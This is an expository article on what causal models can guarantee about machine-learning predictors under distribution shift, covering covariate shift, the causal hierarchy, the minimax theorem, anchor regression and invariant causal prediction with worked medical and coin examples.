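# What causal structure can and cannot guarantee about a learned model's behaviour in new conditions

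## What would a guarantee about unseen conditions have to say?

Generalisation under distribution shift is the problem of knowing how a machine-learning model will behave in conditions that differ from those of its training. It often arises in practice, for example when a hospital buys a diagnostic model trained on another hospital's patients, or when engineers train a driving system partly in a simulator and then put it on the road. One approach comes from causal inference, the study of the effects of actions. It rests on the idea that the processes behind the data, such as the way a disease produces a symptom, may stay the same while the data change. A model of those processes might then support claims about conditions in which nobody has tested it.

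An *environment* is a single setting with its own distribution of data, such as one hospital, one year or one simulator. Many authors call this a "domain". A *source environment* supplied training data, and the *target environment* is the new one that a claim is about. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model receives in use. The *support* of a distribution is the set of values it can produce, so if a hospital treats only adults, the age of six is outside the support of its patients' age distribution.

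### What a test score covers

*Risk* is a predictor's expected loss in one environment. Write $h$ for the predictor, $X$ for its inputs, $Y$ for the quantity it predicts, $\ell$ for the loss and $P_e$ for the distribution in environment $e$. Then

$$R_e(h) = \mathbb{E}_{P_e}[\ell(Y, h(X))].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), minimises the average loss on the pooled training data, which is meant to make the risk small too.

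Held-out test data give an estimate of the risk that comes with a guarantee. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calculates that about 10,000 fresh examples put the measured error within one percentage point of the true error with 95% confidence. That figure relies on a large-sample approximation; an inequality that holds at any sample size raises it to about 15,000. The guarantee requires no knowledge of how the predictor works, provided the test examples are a random sample from the population in which it will be used.

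The score puts no limit on the risk outside that population. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, another chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes an extreme case in which a classifier separates cats from dogs, and all the labels swap in the target environment while the distribution of images stays the same. An error rate of 1% becomes 99%. The source data are the same whether or not the labels will swap, so no way of training or testing on them could reveal the swap in advance.

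The chapter also describes a real startup that wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy men hard to recruit, so it collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or physical activity, and it would also have scored very well on a test set from the same two groups.

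A good test score also does not single out one predictor. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reported that one training pipeline can produce many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data but can behave very differently in deployment. Its examples ranged from computer vision to medical genomics.

### The form of a guarantee

Since some changes defeat every predictor, a guarantee has to name the changes it covers. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of environments that might turn up. The *worst-case risk* of $h$ is its largest risk over that set, and a guarantee has the form

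$$\text{if assumptions } A \text{ hold, then } \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R_e(h) \le b.$$

The choice of $\mathcal{E}$ matters as much as the number $b$. If $\mathcal{E}$ contains only the source environment, a test set is enough to support the guarantee. If it contains every possible distribution, it includes the one with swapped labels, so no useful $b$ exists. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) requires the bound to hold in every causal model that reproduces the source data and respects the stated assumptions, since any of them could be the true one.

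Covariate shift is perhaps the most widely studied assumption of this kind. Under *covariate shift* the distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$, changes, while $P(Y \mid X)$, the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, is *invariant*: it is the same in every environment considered. The target risk then follows from source data by reweighting:

$$R_{\text{target}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\!\left[\frac{P_{\text{target}}(X)}{P_{\text{source}}(X)}\,\ell(Y, h(X))\right].$$

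An input that is three times as common in the target environment as in the source gets a weight of three. Estimating the weights requires a sample of target inputs but no target labels. The formula fails for any input that can occur in the target but not in the source, because its weight would be infinite. So the guarantee also assumes that the target's support lies inside the source's, and inputs beyond the training range need a different kind of argument.

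Even together, the two assumptions guarantee less than they appear to. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the source inputs lie at odd multiples of a small step between 0 and 1, all with label 0, and the target inputs lie at even multiples, all with label 1. No input belongs to both environments, so the labels never conflict and covariate shift holds. The inputs interleave so finely that the two environments give almost the same probability to any interval. Yet the best threshold rule for the source (one label below some cut-off, the other label above it) gets nearly every target example wrong. Adding a very small probability at each missing point makes the supports match but does not help, because a sample of realistic size would hardly ever include the added points.

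### Mechanisms, interventions and confounders

Covariate shift is a bare assumption about distributions. A causal model can supply a reason for it, or a reason to doubt it.

A *structural causal model* (SCM) is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and of noise. One equation together with its noise distribution is a *mechanism*. A causal graph leaves out the details of the equations and keeps an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, have a medical example with a small graph:

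resistance → hypertension → drug → survival, and also resistance → survival.

The technical report of the same title specifies the mechanisms. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to the disease. Of these patients, 95% develop hypertension, and nobody else does. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of those without. With the drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

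In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survive, against 32% of untreated ones, so the drug looks like a success. Suppose a health official then orders it for everyone. Such an order is an *intervention*, which changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others as they were. The notation $do(X = x)$ stands for the simplest kind, which replaces the equation for $X$ with the constant $x$. Survival is 40% under $do(\text{drug} = 0)$ but only 25% under $do(\text{drug} = 1)$, where only the resistant quarter survives, so the drug lowers survival on average.

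The records are misleading because resistance is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables. It leads to treatment, through hypertension, and it also helps patients survive. A confounder can make two variables associated even when neither causes the other, and it often goes unobserved, as resistance does here. Confounding also affects prediction. A predictor that has learned to predict survival for treated patients is wrong about 26% of them in the records and 75% of them after the order, although the only mechanism that changed was the rule for giving out the drug.

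Researchers usually apply causal models to new environments by treating a distribution shift as an intervention. This works for many shifts, such as a new prescribing policy, noisier sensors, or objects in new positions. But Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, name two shifts that fit this approach badly: a change in which variables exist and a change in how cases are selected for the data.

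### Two coins

The drug example came with its mechanisms. Usually there are only data, and a smaller example is enough to show the difficulty.

Let $X$ and $Y$ be fair coins that agree 90% of the time. Both show 1 in 45% of trials, both show 0 in another 45%, and each of the two mismatches occurs in 5%. More than one SCM produces these figures. In one, $X$ is a coin flip, and $Y$ copies $X$ except for a random error one time in ten. In another, $Y$ is a coin flip, and $X$ copies $Y$ with the same rate of error.

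If $X$ causes $Y$, setting $X$ to 1 leaves the copying mechanism intact, so $P(Y = 1 \mid do(X = 1)) = 0.9$. If $Y$ causes $X$, setting $X$ to 1 overrides the copying mechanism and leaves $Y$ a fair coin, so the probability is 0.5. The observational data are identical in the two cases, and more trials would only estimate the same four percentages more precisely.

The predictor that guesses $Y = X$ has a source risk of 10% whether $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$. In a target environment where somebody sets $X$ by hand, its risk is still 10% if $X$ causes $Y$, but 50% if $Y$ causes $X$.

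The same table of percentages could also come from a hidden third coin that $X$ copies exactly and $Y$ copies with errors. In that case, setting $X$ to 1 does nothing to $Y$. If $X$ influences $Y$ and the two also share a hidden cause, then $P(Y = 1 \mid do(X = 1))$ can be anything from 0.45 to 0.95. In half of all trials $X$ is already 1, so setting it changes nothing, and these trials contribute 0.45. In the other half, nobody has seen what $Y$ would do if $X$ were set to 1, so these trials can add anything from 0 to 0.5.

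In *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, Pearl (2012) calls a quantity *identified* if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on the data must also agree on the quantity. If the data and assumptions only confine it to a range, like the one from 0.45 to 0.95, it is *partially identified*.

The direction of the arrow also determines which kind of shift to expect. If $X$ causes $Y$ without confounding, a change in how often $X$ is 1 does not change $P(Y \mid X)$. This is covariate shift. If $Y$ causes $X$, as diseases cause symptoms, the natural assumption is *label shift*, where $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X \mid Y)$ does not. Suppose $Y = 1$ falls from 50% of cases to 10%. Then $X = 1$ correctly indicates $Y = 1$ in 9% of all cases and is a false alarm in another 9%, so $P(Y = 1 \mid X = 1)$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5, but someone who assumed covariate shift would still use 0.9.

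### The causal hierarchy theorem

The problem with the coins is general. Bareinboim and colleagues follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in sorting questions into three layers. Seeing covers $P(Y \mid X)$, doing covers $P(Y \mid do(X))$, and imagining covers counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that for almost every SCM, the lower layers do not settle every question at the higher layers. "Almost every" means that the probability of drawing an exception at random, from any smooth distribution over SCMs, is zero. From seeing to doing there are no exceptions. For any SCM, there is another that generates the same data when nobody intervenes but a different result under some intervention, so data gathered without interventions do not in general determine what interventions would do.

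The proof builds the rival model. If the variables depend on one another, the rival makes all of them depend on one hidden cause and nothing else. If they are independent, the rival contains an effect that produces no correlation in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which treatment and recovery are independent fair coins in the records. In one model the treatment does nothing, and half the patients recover under $do(\text{treatment} = 1)$. In the other, three quarters recover under the same intervention, because half the patients recover with or without the treatment and it would cure a further quarter, none of whom ever gets it in the records.

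Causal inference is still possible with assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues show that if the causal graph is known and has no confounders, the effect of every intervention can be computed from data gathered without intervening. In the coin example, knowing that the only arrow runs from $X$ to $Y$ and that there is no hidden coin is enough to fix the answer at 0.9. Some restrictions on the equations allow us to infer even more. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) cites the case of linear equations with non-Gaussian noise and no confounders, where the whole model can be recovered from the data alone.

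But the assumptions need justification. Ibeling and Icard proved that no statistical test can verify an assumption that would in general let one infer counterfactuals from experiments, even when the order of the variables in time is known. With the coins, knowing that $X$ fell first would rule out $Y$ as its cause but would not rule out the hidden coin. An experiment that sets $X$ would settle the question for the coins, but nobody can run an experiment in a target environment that does not exist yet.

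### Prediction and choice

People want guarantees about how accurate a predictor will be in a new environment and about what an AI agent will choose to do there. An *agent* here is a system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal. The theory represents that goal as a utility, a number that is higher for better outcomes. Risk measures how badly a predictor does, and the equivalent measure for an agent is *regret*, the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the same environment.

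A guarantee of low regret may not be enough to predict an agent's choices. Suppose an agent earns 1 for a correct bet on $Y$ after somebody has set $X$ to 1. If $X$ causes $Y$, betting on 1 earns 0.9 on average and betting on 0 earns 0.1, so anyone who knows that the agent's regret is zero also knows its bet. If $Y$ causes $X$, either bet earns 0.5 on average, so regret is zero whichever bet the agent makes, and knowing this is not enough to predict its choice.

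Past behaviour can be just as uninformative. Suppose two agents have only ever bet on $Y$ after seeing $X$. Both bet that the coins agree, and both win nine times in ten. Each can now pay a small fee to set $X$ to 1, with a prize if $Y$ comes up 1. An agent that acts on a model in which $X$ causes $Y$ will pay, but one whose model has $Y$ causing $X$ will not. Even with a complete record of their earlier bets, an observer could not have predicted which agent would pay.

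## Why might a causal model keep working when other things change?

In the coin example, the rule "guess that $Y$ equals $X$" still worked after somebody set $X$ by hand if $X$ caused $Y$, but not if $Y$ caused $X$. Economists encountered this asymmetry well before machine learning researchers did, because governments wanted forecasts for untried policies, and all the data came from years under the old ones.

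### Autonomy, modularity and independent mechanisms

The economist Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, used a car to illustrate the problem. Tests on a flat, dry road can establish a very accurate relation between accelerator position and top speed, which a driver could use to hold a chosen speed. But the relation depends on every working part of the car, and changing any of them can destroy it. The laws of friction and thermodynamics hold for one part of the car however the other parts change. Haavelmo therefore called these laws highly *autonomous*, and the accelerator relation much less so.

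The term "autonomous" came from the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch. According to a discussion in the conference proceedings *Semaine d'étude sur le role de l'analyse econometrique*, Frisch meant a feature of an economy that stays the same when other things change. The economist Tjalling Koopmans used the term for a relation that can be moved from one model to another. A predictor trained at one hospital and used at another needs this kind of autonomy.

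Robert Lucas turned the idea into a criticism of economic forecasting in "Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique" (1976). The relations in forecasting models came partly from the decisions of households and firms, who take government policy into account. A new policy changes those decisions, and so changes the relations. One of Lucas's examples was the link between inflation and unemployment, which can be simplified by using output in place of unemployment. Suppose that output rises by 1% for every point by which inflation exceeds what people expected. For years inflation averages 2%, and people expect 2%. In the records from those years, each extra point of inflation comes with 1% more output. If the government then raises average inflation to 5%, hoping for 3% more output, the gain lasts only until people expect 5%.

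The forecast fails because the estimated relation leaves out expected inflation, a direct cause of output that had never varied. It does not mistake an effect for a cause, since inflation does affect output in this story. An equation that includes expectations is the same under both policies. Economists have usually responded to the Lucas critique by building models from people's preferences and the available technology, hoping that a change of policy does not alter either.

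Judea Pearl made autonomy a property of a whole model. A set of equations is *modular* if one can replace any equation without changing the others. Interventions are modular by definition, but only evidence can show whether a real change, such as a new tax or a new hospital, leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

In a linear model, the distribution of the target $Y$ given its direct causes is the same in every environment as long as no intervention changes the equation for $Y$ or its noise, and the noise is independent of those causes. The other equations may change in any way, including which variables influence which. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) gives a two-line proof.

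Under the *principle of independent mechanisms*, the mechanisms that make up a system neither influence one another nor carry information about one another, which is a reason to expect modularity in nature. The textbook *Elements of Causal Inference* (Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2017) illustrates this with altitude and temperature. High places are colder because of the physics of the atmosphere, which does not depend on how many towns a country has in its mountains. A rule learned in Austria for predicting a town's temperature from its altitude should therefore also work in Switzerland. A rule for predicting altitude from temperature should transfer less well, because it also depends on how common high towns are in each country.

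In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) give the intuition that a causal mechanism is a property of the physical world and does not depend on what we feed into it. This is plausible for the atmosphere, but less so for Lucas's households, who watch what the government feeds into the economy and change their behaviour in response.

### An example with one cause and one effect

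Let $Y$ be the severity of a disease, $X_1$ a patient's exposure to its cause and $X_2$ the result of a blood test. The mechanisms are

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2,$$

where the three noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is the squared error.

A *causal predictor* uses only the direct causes of the target, so here its prediction of $Y$ is $X_1$. It misses $N_Y$ and has an error of 1. An *all-features predictor* uses every available input. Ordinary training on $X_1$ and $X_2$ gives $(X_1 + X_2)/2$, which equals $X_1 + (X_2 - X_1)/2$. The difference $X_2 - X_1$ equals $N_Y + N_2$, and since the two noise terms have equal variance, half of the difference is the best guess at $N_Y$. This predictor misses $(N_Y - N_2)/2$, so its error in the source environment is 0.5, half that of the causal predictor.

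Now suppose the target hospital has a different machine, which adds $c$ to every blood test. The all-features predictor is off by $(N_Y - N_2 - c)/2$, so its error is $0.5 + c^2/4$. The causal predictor still has an error of 1, so it is more accurate only if $|c|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. For smaller shifts, using the blood test still improves the prediction, even though the test's mechanism has changed.

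Suppose instead that the target hospital faces a new strain that makes the disease worse by $d$ at every level of exposure, so the mechanism of $Y$ itself has shifted. The exposure record carries no information about the strain, so the causal predictor's error rises to $1 + d^2$. The blood test reflects the full change in severity, and the all-features predictor, which gives the test a weight of one half, has an error of $0.5 + d^2/4$, lower than the causal predictor's for every $d$.

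| Change in the target environment | Error of $X_1$ | Error of $(X_1+X_2)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exposure shifts by any amount | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blood test shifts by $c$ | 1 | $0.5 + c^2/4$ |
| Noise in the blood test has variance $s^2$ | 1 | $(1 + s^2)/4$ |
| Blood test always reads $x$ | 1 | $1.25 + x^2/4$ |
| Severity shifts by $d$ | $1 + d^2$ | $0.5 + d^2/4$ |

A change in exposure harms neither predictor, because the distribution of $Y$ given both inputs depends only on the mechanisms of $Y$ and $X_2$. A machine that always gives the same reading harms the all-features predictor more than a moderate shift does. Even if the machine always reads 0, the average in the source hospital, that predictor has an error of 1.25, which is higher than the causal predictor's.

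### The minimax theorem

The causal predictor has the same error in every row of the table except the last. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved a general result about this kind of stability. Let $S$ be a set of inputs for which the distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ is the same in all source environments, and let $\mathcal{E}$ contain every environment that shares this conditional distribution (and meets a technical condition about densities). Then, among all continuous predictors, the conditional mean

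$$f_S(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S]$$

has the smallest worst-case squared error over $\mathcal{E}$. The direct causes of $Y$ are such a set if every environment arises from interventions on variables other than $Y$ and no hidden confounding is present. In that case the causal predictor is a *minimax* solution, meaning that it minimises the maximum risk.

The proof constructs, for any rival predictor $f$, an environment in which $f$ does badly. It starts from any environment $Q$ in $\mathcal{E}$ and builds a new environment $P$ that keeps the joint distribution of $X_S$ and $Y$ from $Q$ but draws all the other inputs independently of them. $P$ also belongs to $\mathcal{E}$, since the distribution of $Y$ given $X_S$ has not changed.

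In $P$ the other inputs are pure noise. Whatever values they take, $f$ becomes some function of $X_S$ alone, and no function of $X_S$ has a smaller squared error than the conditional mean. So $f$ does at least as badly in $P$ as $f_S$ does. And $f_S$ has the same error in $P$ as in $Q$, because it uses only $X_S$. In symbols,

$$R_P(f) \ge R_P(f_S) = R_Q(f_S).$$

This works for every $Q$, including those where $f_S$ does worst, so the worst-case risk of $f$ is at least that of $f_S$.

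In the medical example, $P$ is a hospital that has mixed up its blood samples, so each patient gets a random other patient's result. The distribution of test results is unchanged, with mean 0 and variance 3, but a patient's result now carries no information about that patient. The all-features predictor then has an error of $0.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 2$, compared with 1 for the causal predictor.

The set $\mathcal{E}$ in the theorem is very large, but the conclusion often holds with a much smaller one. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) showed that one environment can be enough, if an intervention there makes the inputs independent of everything hidden that influences $Y$. In the medical example, the hidden influence is $N_Y$. The causal predictor is minimax there even if the only possible target environments are the source hospital and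 one where the test always reads 0.

Without such an environment, the result may not hold. If the only possible change is a shift in the blood test of at most 1, the all-features predictor has a worst-case error of 0.75, which is lower than the causal predictor's, so the causal predictor is not minimax. A user who expects only small shifts but chooses the causal predictor would accept a higher worst-case error in exchange for protection that is never needed.

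The causal predictor can also have the lower average error if environments differ enough. Suppose the shift $c$ varies from hospital to hospital around an average of zero. The average error of $(X_1 + X_2)/2$ is then 0.5 plus a quarter of the variance of $c$, so the causal predictor does better once the variance exceeds 2. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analysed a model with the same graph in which the strength of the effect of $Y$ on $X_2$ varies at random. If the strength varies around zero, regression on the pooled source data never does better than the causal predictor on average over new environments. If it varies around another value, the causal predictor does better once the variance is large enough.

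### What the theorem needs

The theorem requires a set of inputs whose relation to $Y$ will still hold in the target environment. The direct causes of $Y$ meet this requirement only under three conditions.

**All direct causes are observed.** Suppose age also affects severity, but it is unrelated to exposure and nobody records it. If patients in the target hospital are older, severity rises at every level of exposure, as it did with the new strain. A change in an unrecorded cause therefore affects the causal predictor in the same way as a change in the mechanism of $Y$. An indirect cause may not adequately replace a direct one. If living near a factory causes exposure, distance from the factory predicts severity only until the factory installs filters.

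**There is no hidden confounding.** When a hidden variable influences both an input and $Y$, regressing $Y$ on its direct causes no longer recovers their effects. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which $Y = X + 2H + \text{noise}$ and the hidden variable $H$ also raises $X$. The true effect of $X$ is 1, but least squares estimates about 1.67 because $X$ tends to be high when $H$ is high. If somebody sets $X$ to $x$, its value no longer indicates anything about $H$. The least-squares predictor then has a mean squared error of about $5 + 0.44x^2$, compared with 5 for a predictor that uses the true coefficient.

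Christiansen and colleagues make the trade-off explicit. Write $Y = f(X) + \xi$, where $f$ is the true causal function and $\xi$ collects the noise and the hidden influences. Any predictor $g$ then has the risk

$$\mathbb{E}[(f(X) - g(X))^2] + \mathbb{E}[\xi^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[\xi\,(f(X) - g(X))].$$

Choosing $g = f$ removes the first and last terms. But if $X$ carries information about $\xi$, some other $g$ can have lower risk, because its last term can be negative and larger in magnitude than its first. An intervention that cuts the link between $X$ and the hidden variables makes the last term zero, and then no $g$ has lower risk than $f$. The formula also implies that if the worst-case risk of $g$ is no larger than that of the causal predictor $f$, the mean squared difference between their predictions is at most four times the variance of $\xi$ in every environment considered.

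Even when the causal function $f$ would be best, the source data may not determine it. In general they do not when there is one input, the equations are linear, the noise is Gaussian and there is hidden confounding. Regressing $Y$ on its known causes may therefore give a predictor with neither the invariance of $f$ nor the accuracy of the all-features predictor.

**The mechanism of the target is unchanged.** The new strain violates this condition, which can reverse the usual advice to predict from causes. A predictor that uses only the blood test, with $Y = X_2$, has an error of 1 for every $d$, because any shift in severity shifts the test result by the same amount. If only the mechanism of $Y$ can shift, and by any amount, the predictor with the lowest worst-case error uses the effect and leaves out the cause. Rothenhäusler and colleagues found something similar when they shifted a hidden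 confounder. A predictor with the true causal coefficient did worse than ordinary least squares at every size of shift they plotted.

Source data can provide evidence against invariance, since one can test whether a relation differs between source environments. But as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out, source data cannot test whether the relation will also hold in the target environment, so that must be assumed separately.

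### Anchor regression

The causal predictor protects against shifts of any size, but it has a larger error than ordinary regression when little changes. Rothenhäusler and colleagues introduced *anchor regression* as a compromise between the two for linear models. It requires an *anchor*, a variable such as the hospital or the year that records a source of differences in the data and that nothing else in the model influences.

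Suppose that the anchor is the environment. For a predictor with coefficients $b$, let $\mu_e(b)$ be the mean of the residual $Y - X^\top b$ in environment $e$, let $\sigma_e^2(b)$ be its variance there, and let $w_e$ be the environment's share of the data. Anchor regression chooses

$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b \sum_e w_e\left[\sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma\,\mu_e(b)^2\right].$$

The first term measures how scattered the errors are within each environment. The second measures how much the predictions in each environment are too high or too low on average. A predictor that relies on a shifting input will predict too high in some environments and too low in others. The number $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty for these average errors.

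Take two equally large source hospitals, one whose machine adds 1 to every blood test and one whose machine subtracts 1. If the blood test has weight $b_2$, the best weight for exposure is $1 - b_2$, and the objective becomes

$$(1 - b_2)^2 + b_2^2 + \gamma b_2^2.$$

The minimum is at $b_2 = 1/(2 + \gamma)$. The next table gives the error that results when the target hospital's machine adds $c$.

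| $\gamma$ | Predictor | $c = 0$ | $c = 1$ | $c = 2$ | $c = 3$ | $c = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(X_1 + X_2)/2$ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 6.75 |
| 1 | $(2X_1 + X_2)/3$ | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.56 | 3.33 |
| 5 | $(6X_1 + X_2)/7$ | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.27 |
| $\infty$ | $X_1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With $\gamma = 1$, anchor regression is ordinary least squares on the pooled data. Pooling already gives the blood test less weight than it would get in a single hospital, because the two machines give different readings. As $\gamma$ grows, the predictor approaches the causal one. With $\gamma = 5$, anchor regression does better than the causal predictor until $|c|$ reaches about 3.46.

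The main theorem about anchor regression shows that, in a linear SCM, the value of the objective equals the worst-case risk over a set of shifts whose size depends on $\gamma$. With a single shifting variable, as here, the set contains all shifts up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the root mean square shift in the source data. So with $\gamma = 5$, the guarantee covers every $c$ between about −2.24 and 2.24. The worst-case error over that range is 0.86, the lowest any linear predictor can achieve, compared with 1 for the causal predictor and 1.11 for least squares. With several shifting variables, the set is an ellipsoid whose shape comes from the source shifts.

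The parameter $\gamma$ also has an interpretation that needs no causal model. If the inputs, the target and the anchor are jointly Gaussian, anchor regression minimises a quantile of the risk across values of the anchor, and $\gamma$ determines which quantile. When $\gamma$ is about 3.84, for example, it minimises the 95th percentile of the risk.

As $\gamma$ grows, anchor regression approaches the *instrumental variables* estimate, which recovers the causal effect of the inputs if the anchor affects $Y$ only through them, shares no hidden cause with $Y$, and moves the inputs in enough different ways. Rothenhäusler and colleagues also allow the anchor to affect $Y$ or hidden variables directly. The limit may then not be the causal predictor, but the guarantee still holds.

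For instance, suppose the two source hospitals have identical machines but different strains of the disease, one that raises severity by 1 and one that lowers it by 1. The same calculation now gives the blood test a weight of $(1 + \gamma)/(2 + \gamma)$. With $\gamma = 5$, the predictor is $(X_1 + 6X_2)/7$, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches $X_2$ alone. Kennerberg and Wit (2023), in *Worst-risk minimization in generalized structural equation models*, derive a related worst-case formula for models whose causal coefficients can vary at random. They write that anchor regression does not allow shifts on the target, but the original model does, and in this example those shifts determine the answer.

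Anchor regression protects against larger versions of the differences between the source environments. If the source hospitals differ only in their machines, a large $\gamma$ shifts weight to exposure and leaves the predictor more vulnerable to a new strain. The guarantee also depends on how well the anchor records those differences. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where only a noisy measurement of the anchor is available, such as a rough indicator of patients' socioeconomic status. If there is one anchor variable and half of the measurement's variance is noise, $\gamma = 5$ protects only against shifts up to $\sqrt{3}$ times the typical size, instead of $\sqrt{5}$. A user generally can't tell from the data how noisy a single measurement is, and so may not know how much protection is missing. A modified method restores the full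 guarantee if there are two sufficiently different measurements with independent errors.

Rare shifts cause another problem, because the size of the protected set depends on an average. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, gives an example with two inputs. In 90% of the data the first input shifts by 1 in either direction, and in the other 10% the second input shifts by 3. Covering the rare shifts requires $\gamma = 10$, which also protects against shifts of 3 in the first input, three times as large as that input's shifts in the data. The extra protection reduces accuracy in the common environments. Londschien therefore averages the penalty over only the worst-affected part of the data. With the worst 10%, $\gamma = 1$ is enough to cover the rare shifts.

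Londschien also proved that the original guarantee holds when environments differ in how noisy they are, as long as the noise is uncorrelated with the anchor. But the bound is then based on the average noise level, so a target hospital with unusually noisy data can have an error above it, even if the hospital's shift lies inside the protected set.

One way to choose $\gamma$ is to leave out each source environment in turn and see which value gives the best predictions for it. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, found that this usually selected values between 1 and 4. These were reasonable for hospitals that resembled the sources but too small for the most unusual ones, including a children's hospital in China. Differences among the source environments indicate how large a typical shift is, but the shift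 to a new environment may be larger.

### How far does stability reach?

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward defines a causal relation as one that is invariant under some interventions, but not necessarily all. For example, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to its extension until the spring is pulled so hard that it deforms. The relation is still causal because it holds under some interventions on the extension. The relation between a barometer reading and a storm is not causal, because moving the needle by hand never brings a storm. For Woodward, invariance comes in degrees, as autonomy did for Haavelmo, and part of knowing a causal relation is knowing where it stops holding.

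Woodward also defended modularity with Daniel Hausman. On their view, if two equations describe distinct mechanisms, it should be possible in principle to interfere with one mechanism without affecting the other. A set of equations that does not allow this misrepresents the mechanisms.

Nancy Cartwright denies that causal relations are always modular, meaning that each can be changed without altering the others. In *Hunting Causes and Using Them* (2007), she gives the example of a carburettor, the part of an older engine that mixes fuel with air. Several of the equations that describe it depend on the shape of the same chamber, so changing the shape to alter one relation also alters the others, although each is causal. One could reasonably reply that including the chamber's shape as a variable would make the equations modular again, but this requires someone who already knows how the carburettor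 works.

Cartwright argues more broadly in *The Dappled World* (1999) that regular behaviour comes from particular arrangements of parts, which must be stable and shielded from interference. Without such an arrangement, we have no grounds to expect the regularity. Stability is therefore local, and each claim that a relation will hold elsewhere needs its own argument.

Such an argument has to cover causes that a plan might leave out, as a case in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), by Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie, shows. A nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave mothers extra food and advice about feeding their children, and malnutrition fell. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little effect, because in many households men did the shopping and mothers-in-law shared out the food. The plan left out whether the mother controls the food, much as expected inflation was left out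 in the Lucas example. A larger trial in Tamil Nadu would not have revealed the problem if nearly all the mothers there controlled the food.

Woodward's account can accommodate this case because the relation between mothers' knowledge and children's health was invariant over a range that did not include those households. Woodward and Cartwright differ mostly in where they start. Woodward treats some invariance as part of what it means for a relation to be causal, so a causal finding comes with a range, however narrow. Cartwright expects whoever uses the finding elsewhere to show that it holds there. Cartwright's demand matters more for a guarantee, because the set $\mathcal{E}$ has to include the target environment. Even with strong evidence that exposure causes a disease, somebody has to study the strain at the next hospital to find out whether it is the same.

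## Can a learner find the invariant relations in its training data?

The minimax theorem assumes a known set of inputs whose relation to $Y$ is invariant, but often nobody knows the causal graph well enough to identify such a set. Data from several source environments can help. If the relation between a blood test and a disease differs between two hospitals, it is not invariant, and a learner can discard it without knowing why it differs.

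### Invariant causal prediction

Peters and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical procedure, *invariant causal prediction* (ICP). Its main form assumes that $Y$ depends linearly on some set of inputs $S^*$, such as the direct causes of $Y$, with the same coefficients and the same noise distribution in every environment. The procedure has three steps.

1. For every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, regress $Y$ on that subset and test whether the relation is the same in all environments. A fast version of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.
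2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject at a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 5%.
3. Output the inputs that belong to all of the remaining subsets.

If $\hat S$ is the output, then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The proof is short. The test wrongly rejects $S^*$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Otherwise, $S^*$ is one of the sets being intersected, so the intersection contains only variables in $S^*$. The procedure does not require knowing which variables differ between the environments, or in what order the variables influence one another. It also gives confidence intervals for the causal coefficients, which hold with probability at least $1 - 2\alpha$.

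In the medical example, exposure $X_1$ raises severity $Y$, which raises the blood test result $X_2$. The next table shows which sets of inputs pass when there are two source hospitals and plenty of data.

| Difference between the hospitals | No inputs | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure is higher by 1 | fails | passes | fails | passes | $X_1$ |
| Blood test reads higher by 1 | passes | passes | fails | fails | empty set |
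| Both of these | fails | passes | fails | fails | $X_1$ |
| New strain raises severity by 1 | fails | fails | fails | fails | no set passes |

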